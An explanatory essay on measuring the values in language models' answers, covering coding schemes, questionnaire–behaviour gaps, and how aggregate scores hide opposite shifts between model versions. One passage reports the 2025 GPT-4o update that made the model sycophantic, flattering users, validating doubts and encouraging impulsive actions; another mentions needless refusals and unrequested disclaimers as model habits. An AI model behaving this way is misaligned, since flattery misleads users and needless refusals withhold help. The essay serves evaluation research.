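# Measuring the values expressed in individual language model answers, and what average scores hide

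## What it means to measure the values in a model's answers

Measuring the values in a language model's answers means recording which considerations about what is good, right or worth wanting appear in them, and how often. People ask chatbots questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to change careers, how to handle a quarrel with a friend, or whether a country should admit more immigrants. Giving any useful reply involves weighing competing considerations. Researchers label the considerations in each reply, much as social scientists code interviews or newspaper editorials, and then compare the labels across topics, languages, wordings and models.

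### Language models, post-training and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the program and adjusts its internal weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

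Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions with good example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Next comes preference optimization, which uses ranked answers, typically two replies to the same prompt with one marked as better, and makes replies like the better one more likely. Some methods first train a "reward model" to predict these rankings, while others train on the pairs directly. Many developers now add a round of training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

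A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates capability evaluations, which test how well a model performs certain tasks, from propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely it is to respond in certain ways. A multiple-choice chemistry exam tests capability and comes with an answer key. Measuring values means measuring propensity, and there is no answer key for questions such as whether a person should move away from home.

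### One answer about a job offer

Suppose a user writes that a company in another city has offered a job paying 30 percent more than the present one. The city is a six-hour drive from the user's parents, who are both in their late seventies. Should the user take it? An invented reply might run:

> A 30 percent raise would give you a cushion you don't have now, and that matters. But your parents are in their late seventies, and the years when you can help them in person are limited. Have you asked them what they would want? I can't tell how much support they will need. If someone nearby can step in, I would lean towards taking the job and setting aside part of the raise for regular visits. It is your decision, and neither choice would make you selfish.

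An expressed value is a normative consideration (one about what matters or what ought to be), such as honesty or thrift, that an answer states or visibly acts on. Several are easy to find in this answer. The remark about a cushion gives weight to financial security. The next sentence adds care for one's parents, and the question about what they would want treats their wishes as important too. "I can't tell from here" expresses honesty without using the word. The close leaves the choice to the user, which most readers would call respect for autonomy, and offers reassurance, which some would call kindness and others good manners. Another reader might add prudence, because of the money set aside for visits, or combine the parents' needs and wishes into one value.

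The answer also has a stance, or position on a topic, which researchers usually code as support, neutral or oppose. This answer leans towards taking the job, on a condition. Coders need a rule for whether a conditional yes counts as support or neutral.

### Two working definitions

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They define a value as a normative consideration that steers a model's reasoning or its choice of response. They used Claude itself to identify values that the assistant endorses or helps the user pursue, introduces unprompted, or implies by how it redirects a request or frames a choice. Claude labels each value in one to four words, without choosing from a fixed list.

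One example comes from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A user demands proof that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden under Islamic law. The assistant declines to rule, describes scholarly opinion on both sides and recommends asking a qualified scholar. The labels for this answer were epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. When the researchers restricted the labelling to values the assistant states explicitly, only epistemic humility and deference to expertise remained.

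Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, start from topics instead. They treat a value as a position that lies behind a model's answers and that nobody can observe directly, and they take the stance of an answer as its visible sign. For a topic *T*, such as immigration, they assemble a set of questions *X<sub>T</sub>*, have the model *θ* generate answers *y* to each question *x*, and estimate how probable it is that each answer supports, is neutral on or opposes the topic. The model's value on the topic is the average of those probabilities:

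$$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big(p(\text{support}\mid x,y,T),\;p(\text{neutral}\mid x,y,T),\;p(\text{oppose}\mid x,y,T)\Big)$$

The symbol *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the distribution the model draws its answers from. Suppose there are only two answers, one scored 0.7 support, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 oppose, and the other 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The value on the topic is then their average, which is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The topic has to stay the same for every answer. If the question is whether a country should stop immigration, a "yes" counts as opposition, because the topic is immigration, not the proposal to stop it.

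The two definitions miss different things in the job offer example. A stance coder might record 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral on moving away for work, with no mention of the parents, and a reply that recommended the job purely for the money could receive the same numbers. A coder following Huang and colleagues would list financial security and care for parents, but a reply that weighed the same considerations and advised staying put could produce an identical list. The three stance options also stay the same for every topic and model version, which makes change easy to compute. Open labels grow in number, and Huang and colleagues ended up with 3,307 of them, which they had to sort into groups before they could draw many conclusions.

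### Values held, tone, and answers to questionnaires

In psychology, values are enduring beliefs that guide behaviour. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, takes this definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. An expressed value is a property of a text, and it does not always reflect a lasting belief. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when models wrote prayers at users' request. Religious devotion guides the content of a prayer and so fits their definition, but they saw no clear grounds for saying that the model holds that value. They add that the model's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance, since it refuses other requests. Bhatia and colleagues refer to latent values, but they compute an average over texts, which would be the same whatever produced them.

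Tone is harder to separate from values. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that in two widely used preference datasets, the better and worse answers in a pair differed mostly in length, tone and style, and hardly in stance. A model may therefore sound quite different after training while its positions stay the same. One rough test is to rewrite an answer and see what remains. Shortening the job-offer reply to "More money, but your parents are old. Ask them. Go if someone nearby can help. Your call." keeps most of the considerations but removes the warmth.

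Researchers differ on whether to count warmth as a value. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, counts it as one and compares conversations on scales running from warmth to rigor and from depth to brevity. The researchers point out that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan could come away with different impressions of its quality, depending on which values shaped the feedback. That is a fair reason to count warmth, since encouragement implies a judgement about the plan. The case for counting brevity looks weaker. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with a conversation in which the assistant only shortened product titles. Their general labelling produced helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while their labelling of explicit statements produced no values. They kept such service values, so their totals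 include much that another research group might classify as style.

It would be easier to ask the model about its values. Psychologists do this with people, using instruments such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person who values something, such as looking after those close to them, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person on a six-point scale. Researchers have given the same items to models. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) used a 57-item version with six models.

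Questionnaire scores look consistent but predict a model's other answers poorly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to real user queries. The study used ratings from 681 people to determine which values went with which reply. Two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The average correlation between questionnaire and replies was only about 0.3, and for the longer version it ranged from −0.08 in one model to 0.72 in another. Part of the problem is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues reworded them to make this less obvious, the models' scores became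 less consistent. The human raters' questionnaire scores, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether questionnaires written for humans suit models badly, using 300 new items about habits particular to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of what the models wrote, though the correlation for wordiness was 0.40. The items concern conduct more than values, and 25 models is a small sample, but the human ratings were reliable enough that a correlation above 0.5 would have shown up.

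Studies with other designs also found differences between the values models state and how they behave. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire and behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher self-ratings went with lower scores in behaviour. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models and found a mismatch between stated values and chosen actions that varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that explicit reasoning did not remove the mismatch.

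Anyone who wants to know which values a model's advice expresses has to read the advice. Song and colleagues, however, used ready-made replies because they consider labelling free-form answers too prone to error.

### Levels of reporting

The unit of analysis is the piece of text that receives a label, which can be a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation. Researchers then pool the labels over larger groups, and each level of pooling changes what the result describes.

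| Level | What the result describes | In the job-offer case |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The values in one sentence | Care for parents, in the sentence about their age |
| Answer | The values or stance of one reply | Financial security alongside care for parents; a leaning towards the job |
| Conversation | Everything the model wrote in one exchange | The same, plus whatever it adds once the user mentions a sister living nearby |
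| Topic | Many answers on one subject | How often replies about work and family bring up care for parents |
| Framing | Answers to one issue under different wordings | Replies to "Should I take it?" beside replies to "Would I be abandoning them?" |
| Whole model | All the answers in a study | One figure for how often the model expresses care for family |

Labeling small units of text shows where a value appears but can lose the context that gives a sentence its meaning. A label on a whole conversation records only that a value such as honesty was present somewhere in what may be thirty exchanges. Huang and colleagues label conversations, as does Anthropic's later study. Bhatia and colleagues label single answers, five to each question, and average them over fifty questions per topic.

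A slice is a subset of answers that share a topic, language, task or wording and that researchers report separately. The prevalence of a value is the share of answers in a slice in which the value is present. The model's value profile for that slice is the full set of prevalences or stances. The Anthropic researchers sliced by model and language, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. Researchers can also slice by the role the model plays. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, scores on a given trait differed by an average of 23.4 percentage points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of four roles, which included deciding in the first person, advising someone else and carrying out a task.

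### Aggregate scores and their uses

An aggregate score is the average of a model's results over many questions, topics or wordings. On an ordinary benchmark, it is often the share of questions answered correctly. To average values, researchers first have to assign numbers to the answers, such as 1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for oppose.

People rely on such numbers to make decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. In a January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST calls automated benchmarks a common instrument that may be especially useful to organisations lacking time, expertise or resources.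 Automatic scoring can also handle very large numbers of answers, and it applies the same criteria to every model so that they can be compared. A person choosing between two assistants cannot read thousands of transcripts and often has only a single ranking to go on.

Average scores can also reveal problems during training. Bhatia and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on their fine-tuned models to check for a loss of general ability and found none. The International Network still advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately and to read transcripts, because aggregate metrics may not show misread instructions and subtle refusals. The Network wrote that advice for tests of ability, where most items at least have a better and a worse answer.

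## How an average score can hide a change in values

A model's average score can stay the same while the values in its answers change. Scores may rise on some topics and fall on others, so the changes cancel out. The score may not measure the value that changed. Or people may start asking a different mix of questions, so the later average is based on different material from the earlier one.

### Movements that cancel

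Suppose researchers record how often a model's answers support each of four policies, before and after an update. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Nuclear power | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Assisted dying | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Rent control | 50% | 35% | −15 |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that nothing had happened. Net change is the average of the changes with their signs kept, and gross change is the average with the signs removed:

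$$\text{net}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-b_k),\qquad \text{gross}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|a_k-b_k|$$

Here *K* is the number of slices, *b<sub>k</sub>* is the figure for slice *k* before the update, and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the figure after it. The net change in the table is zero. The gross change, or mean absolute change, is (20 + 20 + 15 + 15) / 4 = 17.5 points.

Spread measures how far the slices lie from their own mean at a single moment, usually as a standard deviation. In the example it rises from 0 to 17.7 points. Spread cannot replace gross change, because slices can trade places without changing it. Suppose a second update took immigration down to 30 percent and nuclear power up to 70, and also swapped the scores of the other two topics. The mean would still be 50 and the spread 17.7, but the gross change would be 35 points.

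The slices can also be wordings of one question. For example, researchers might ask about immigration in two ways, one mentioning labour shortages and the other housing. Before the update, the model might support immigration half the time under both wordings, and afterwards 80 percent of the time under one and 20 percent under the other. The gross change would be 30 points, but the average for immigration would stay at 50 percent, so even a table with a row for every topic would not show the change.

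Numerical coding can hide a change too. If support is coded as 1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1, a model that is always neutral averages 0, and so does a model that supports a policy half the time and opposes it the other half. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this by keeping the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers separate.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found a real case of cancellation in a common test of values. The test presents a dilemma that no rule settles and makes the model choose between two options, labelled A and B. Because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for, researchers swap the labels in half the trials and average the results. Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, 20 under each ordering. It therefore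 chose each option half the time and scored 0.50, as a model with no preference between them would.

When the researchers reached Opus through a subscription command-line tool, it favoured the same letter under both orderings on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, or 61 percent. When they used Anthropic's programming interface instead, still without reasoning, the share fell to 39 percent and the model's choices became much more one-sided. Switching reasoning on cut the share further, to 22 percent, but did not make the choices more one-sided. Won and colleagues argue that the first set of answers could not support a reading of neutrality, though they do not treat the later answers as the model's true values. They recommend reporting the share of letter-bound dilemmas next to any such score.

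### Comparing model versions question by question

The most thorough evidence of cancellation comes from ordinary benchmarks, where researchers can compare two versions of a model on the same questions. Churn is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. When every question scores 1 or 0, churn equals gross change.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In 145 comparisons, the original and the copy had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. When scores were identical, the median churn, meaning the share of questions that changed in either direction, was 7.2 percent.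 Across all the comparisons, the typical churn was about five times the typical net change in score.

Some churn may be noise, since a model that picks its words partly at random can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with this by borrowing the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than the error of the questionnaire. In the adapted version a benchmark question takes the patient's place, and its score *p* is the share of ten attempts that the model gets right. For question *i* and versions 1 and 2:

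$$\text{RCI}_i=\frac{p_{i,2}-p_{i,1}}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SEM}_1^2+\text{SEM}_2^2},\qquad \text{SEM}=SD(p)\sqrt{1-r}$$

*SD(p)* is the standard deviation of the scores across questions. The reliability *r* measures how well two random halves of the ten attempts agree, corrected for each half having only five attempts. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the Llama models in the study, *S*<sub>diff</sub> was 0.085, so a question's score had to change by about 0.17, or in practice by two attempts out of ten.

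Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both with 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Results did not change reliably on 79 percent of the questions for Llama and 72 percent for Qwen, largely because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Of the 652 questions with room for change in the Qwen pair, Qwen 3 did better on 47 percent and worse on 39 percent, a difference of 52 questions. Both newer models improved in economics and psychology, but Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

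Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. To see how much change chance alone could produce, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted again. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were fewer than the 299 needed to reach the top 5 percent of the shuffled results, so the evidence for its losses is weaker than the evidence for its gains. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, with 426 reliably changed questions in the full set but 591 in a subset of it. Finally, some movement towards the middle is expected, because a model's score on a question it never gets right can only improve. Cacioli accepts this but argues that it would not explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

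Most benchmark runs use a single answer per question, with the model always taking its most probable next word. On the Llama pair, this method missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42 percent. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83, or 25 percent, had not reliably changed. The abstract describes this as 25 percent of unchanged items, but those 83 are only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,570 unchanged questions.

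The Qwen and Llama models are small, and ten attempts is not many. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran a larger test on three commercial OpenAI models, asking each model 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the model's success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points.

| Upgrade | Test | Net change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
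|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

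Gains and losses occurred together in every row, and also in the three direct comparisons between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu also shuffled the version labels. In every comparison, at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, so noise is a poor explanation for the results. However, they chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the shares would be lower on easier material.

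All three studies show that averages can hide opposite changes in correctness between model versions, but they are not evidence that values change. Opposite changes might cancel out more often in values than in correctness, though none of the studies tested this. Developers try to raise accuracy on every subject, while nothing obvious pushes a model's stances on rent control and assisted dying in the same direction.

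### Values outside the score

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. The company's evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update. Three days later it began to withdraw it.

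Splitting the mathematics and coding results more finely would not have exposed the problem, because none of those tests measured how readily the model agreed with people. The user trial may even have been misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a model could do better in such a trial because it was more sycophantic. General ability tests do not measure values either, and the models that Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned kept their benchmark results while their stances drifted.

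The scoring rule can also hide a difference between models, even when the score covers the right answers. The instruction-following test that Xu and Wu used has a strict rule and a loose one that allows small formatting faults. On the same answers, accuracy fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.9 points under the strict rule and by 0.04 points under the loose one. In an exploratory check, Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

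In a study of values, the codebook determines whether a change in a model's answers counts as a change in its position. Suppose a model used to tell people with elderly parents to take the job in another city, and now tells them to take it if someone nearby can help. The recorded stance stays the same if the codebook classes a conditional yes as support, but changes in every such conversation if it classes a conditional yes as neutral.

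### A changed mix of questions

Claude's expressed values depend heavily on what people ask. Anthropic found that Claude disproportionately brings up healthy boundaries and mutual respect when people want advice about romantic relationships, and historical accuracy when they ask it to analyse controversial events. An average over real conversations therefore changes whenever people's interests change, which can happen quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. A United Nations University summary of the research adds that requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent of use, while writing tasks declined.

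Suppose mutual respect appears in 40 percent of a model's answers to questions unrelated to work and 10 percent of its answers to questions about work. If 53 percent of questions are unrelated to work, mutual respect appears in 25.9 percent of all answers. If the share of questions unrelated to work grows to 70 percent, that figure rises to 31 percent, even though the model answers each kind of question exactly as before.

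Suppose the developer also updates the model, and mutual respect falls from 40 to 34 percent outside work and from 10 to 7 percent at work. With the new mix of questions, the overall figure is 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 7 = 25.9 percent, so the average has not moved even though the value has become rarer in both settings.

Researchers can separate the two effects if they know each slice's share of the questions. Write *w<sub>k</sub>* for the share of slice *k*, *y<sub>k</sub>* for the prevalence in it and *ȳ* for the overall prevalence, with 0 and 1 for the earlier and later periods. Then:

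$$\bar y_1-\bar y_0=\underbrace{\sum_k w_{k,1}\,(y_{k,1}-y_{k,0})}_{\text{rate effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (w_{k,1}-w_{k,0})\,(y_{k,0}-\bar y_0)}_{\text{share effect}}$$

The rate effect comes from changes inside the slices and the share effect from changes in the mix. In the example the rate effect is −5.1 points and the share effect +5.1. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) sets out decompositions of this kind for metrics in general. It explains that the second sum subtracts the earlier overall rate so that the share effect is positive when slices with above-average rates make up more of the total. The decomposition only accounts for differences in mix that the slices capture. If people outside work have also started asking more about marriage and less about recipes, the formula counts the result as a change in the model.

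In its comparison of Claude models, Anthropic handled the problem statistically by controlling for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. A fixed set of questions removes the problem, but the choice of questions then determines how much each topic counts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of model rankings based on people's preferences, found that rankings for some categories of prompt differed from the overall ranking, and that strong results on rare kinds of task barely affected the total. Rare topics likewise have little effect on an average values score. If a topic makes up 2 percent of the questions, a 40-point change in stance on it moves the average by 0.8 points.

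### False alarms in fine slices

Researchers who look at enough slices will find changes in some of them even when the model is the same. Gross change is especially sensitive to this noise because it ignores the direction of each change, so random increases and decreases cannot cancel. With 250 answers per topic and true support of 50 percent, two measurements of an unchanged model will differ by about 3.6 points on average, if each answer is an independent draw. The 17.5 points in the four-topic example would be far above that level, but a gross change of 4 points would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

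Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. In its later study, Anthropic labelled conversations for 339 values across three models, which form three pairs. Comparing every value in every pair would take 1,017 tests. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large when there is no real difference, is below 5 percent. If the three models expressed exactly the same values, about 51 of the 1,017 tests would still show a significant difference. The study also covered 20 languages, which form 190 pairs. Testing every value for each pair would produce more than 3,000 false alarms if values didn't differ between languages.

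These false alarms would also look like a coherent shift in character, because warmth, encouragement and positivity tend to appear in the same answers. A sample that happens to contain a few extra warm conversations can push several labels past the threshold at once.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,017 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5 percent, but it misses many real but modest changes. It suits cases where a single wrong claim would do damage, such as an accusation that a developer has shifted a model's politics.

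Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict approach that allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k* / 1,017. They find the last p-value that falls below its limit, then accept it and every smaller one. If 100 values pass, the limit for the hundredth is about 0.005, and on average no more than about five of the 100 should be false. This is usually the better choice for a first survey of hundreds of values, since researchers can check the ones that pass.

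A value that fails such a test may still have changed, because there may be too few answers to tell. Singh calculates that, at typical churn, an evaluator needs about 1,855 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that two accuracy scores lie within 2 points of each other, even if the true difference is zero. In very large samples, by contrast, even small differences are significant. With 100,000 conversations per model, a difference of less than half a percentage point in a common value would count as significant, so Xu and Wu set a minimum size for a change as well as a significance threshold.

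Repeating the measurement is a more direct check. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reported two gaps between model versions. When the researchers collected fresh answers about a day later, only one of the gaps appeared again.

Small slices need a different treatment, because their figures swing widely even when nobody is running hundreds of tests. In Xu and Wu's knowledge test, accuracy in military science fell by 27.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That slice contained four questions. Asking each of them 50 times gives a precise result for those four, but says little about military science in general. In partial pooling, researchers pull each slice's estimate towards the overall average, and pull harder when the slice is small:

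$$\hat c_k=\lambda_k c_k+(1-\lambda_k)\,\bar c,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_k}$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the change observed in slice *k*, *c̄* is the overall change, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of questions in the slice. *σ* is how much changes vary between questions within a slice, and *τ* is how much the true changes vary between slices. Suppose *σ* is 20 points and *τ* is 5. The observed change in military science then gets a weight of only one fifth, and with an overall gain of 2.3 points, the estimated change shrinks from −27.5 to −3.7. Science has 180 questions, so its observed change gets a weight of 92 percent, and the estimate goes from +0.6 to +0.7.

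Partial pooling assumes that slices resemble one another, and for values this assumption may be wrong in the cases that matter. If a model's stance on immigration reversed while its other stances stayed the same, and the study had only a handful of questions on immigration, pooling would shrink the reversal to almost nothing. Researchers can publish the raw figure beside the pooled one, but they can only find out which is more accurate by asking more questions about immigration.

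## Annotation schemes for values

An annotation scheme is the list of labels that coders may use, together with the rules for applying them. Its designer must decide where the labels come from, what each label records, how much text it covers, and whether an implied value counts. The results depend heavily on these decisions. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, measured ten values in the same 791 blogs, once with language models and once by counting words from a fixed list. For each value, the two scores correlated at no more than 0.14, and for power the correlation was practically zero. The researchers took the positive signs of the correlations as support for their method, but with correlations this low, a blogger's score under one method barely predicts the score under the other.

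### Schwartz's values as a codebook

Many researchers use a list of values from psychology. The most common is Schwartz's, which began in 1992 with ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to you), tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, tend to conflict. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values, splitting security into personal and societal security, for example, and benevolence into caring and dependability.

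Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition also known as ValueEval'24, used the 19 values to code news articles and party manifestos one sentence at a time. Entrants wrote software to find the values each sentence refers to and decide whether the sentence presents each one as attained or constrained. For example, a sentence reporting that a town has finished its flood barrier would present societal security as attained, and one reporting that the barrier has cracked would present it as constrained. The data file has an "attained" column and a "constrained" column for each value, so each sentence gets 38 numbers. A 1 goes in the column that applies. Two zeros mean that the sentence doesn't refer to the value, and 0.5 in both columns means that it does but the direction is unclear.

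A writer can describe a value as constrained and still support it. Someone who warns about a cracked flood barrier, for example, obviously cares about safety. Subtracting constrained mentions from attained ones to measure how strongly a writer supports a value would therefore often give the opposite of the right answer.

Several definitions include rules for telling similar values apart. Helping family and friends counts as benevolence, while helping strangers or social groups counts as universalism. Protecting a group counts as societal security if the motive is to prevent danger, and as universalism if the motive is empathy or justice. The value "power: resources" applies only when money is an important part of the reasoning, so a mention of costs or budgets isn't enough.

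The best entry scored an F1 of 0.39 at finding values, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the software's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. The same entry scored 0.63 on protecting nature, which has a distinctive vocabulary, and 0 on humility, which is rare in political texts. Telling attained values from constrained ones was much easier, with a top score of 0.83, though that is a choice between only two options.

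### Teaching the scheme to 66 coders

The competition's texts came from a project coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) report that 66 coders, all with research experience in values, labelled 2,648 texts containing 74,231 sentences. The texts were in nine languages: Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish.

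Coders began with a written guide, then worked through flashcards at four levels of difficulty. Each card showed a sentence and a set of possible values. Finally, they all labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and discussed their differences. During the year of coding, team leaders met every week to settle difficult cases and added their decisions to the guide. When two coders still disagreed about a text, an experienced curator chose between the labels, adjusted the passage or discarded the label.

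Under the guide, coders had to put what a text states openly ahead of what it implies, and look for one dominant value when several seemed possible. They still disagreed about a passage that argued for simpler licence tests so that more qualified drivers could take children to school safely. One coder labelled it as universalism, because it showed concern for the children, and another as societal security. The rule about motives is meant to separate these two values, but the passage supports either reading.

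Some features of the dataset come from the procedure more than from the texts. Coders highlighted passages of any length, but the published file has one row per sentence, and a label on a three-sentence passage appears in all three rows. Long arguments therefore count several times. The teams also picked articles that looked likely to contain values, because earlier research had found identifiable values in only about a third of texts. This means the dataset cannot show how common a value is in the news generally. The guide favoured "attained" in doubtful cases, which is probably part of why coders marked most values, though not security, as attained more often than constrained.

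Some results also suggest that the labels mean what they should. Conservative parties' manifestos were most strongly associated with tradition, and green parties' manifestos stressed protecting nature. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle often appeared together more than chance would predict. Surprisingly, hedonism and tradition appeared together 2.4 times as often as expected, apparently because the texts mentioned festivals and national celebrations.

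The scheme fits advice from a chatbot less well. According to its definitions, personal security and caring will seldom appear because they apply only to individuals and the people close to them, but advice is mostly about such people. A bigger problem is that none of the 19 values covers intellectual honesty or sound reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that more than half of the values Claude expressed were practical or epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), and that few of the frameworks of human values they examined covered epistemic ones.

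### Labels drawn from the answers

Researchers can sort coders' own labels into groups instead of starting with a list. Huang and colleagues converted each of Claude's open labels into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for labels with similar meanings, and grouped the labels with k-means clustering. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the labels, assigns each label to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers then generated a name for each group and edited the names by hand.

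Open labelling can find values that no psychologist thought to list. The labels in that study included "filial piety" and "architectural clarity". But the list depends on the conversations and the coder's vocabulary, so a second study would produce a different one. To compare models over time, researchers have to stop changing the list. Anthropic did this in its later study by merging the 3,307 original labels into 339 and using those as a fixed codebook.

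In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches. They trained language models to extract full statements, instead of one-word labels, from a text and sort them into observations (claims of fact), evaluations (judgements of quality) and agendas (claims about what should happen). The models also recorded whether each statement belonged to the author or to someone else in the text, which matters for chatbots because their answers often report other people's views. A separate model then checked every text against every statement. In 50 comments that GPT-4 wrote for and against standardized tests in college admissions, the two sides disagreed about how good the tests are but both strongly supported fair admissions, an agreement that a stance label would have missed.

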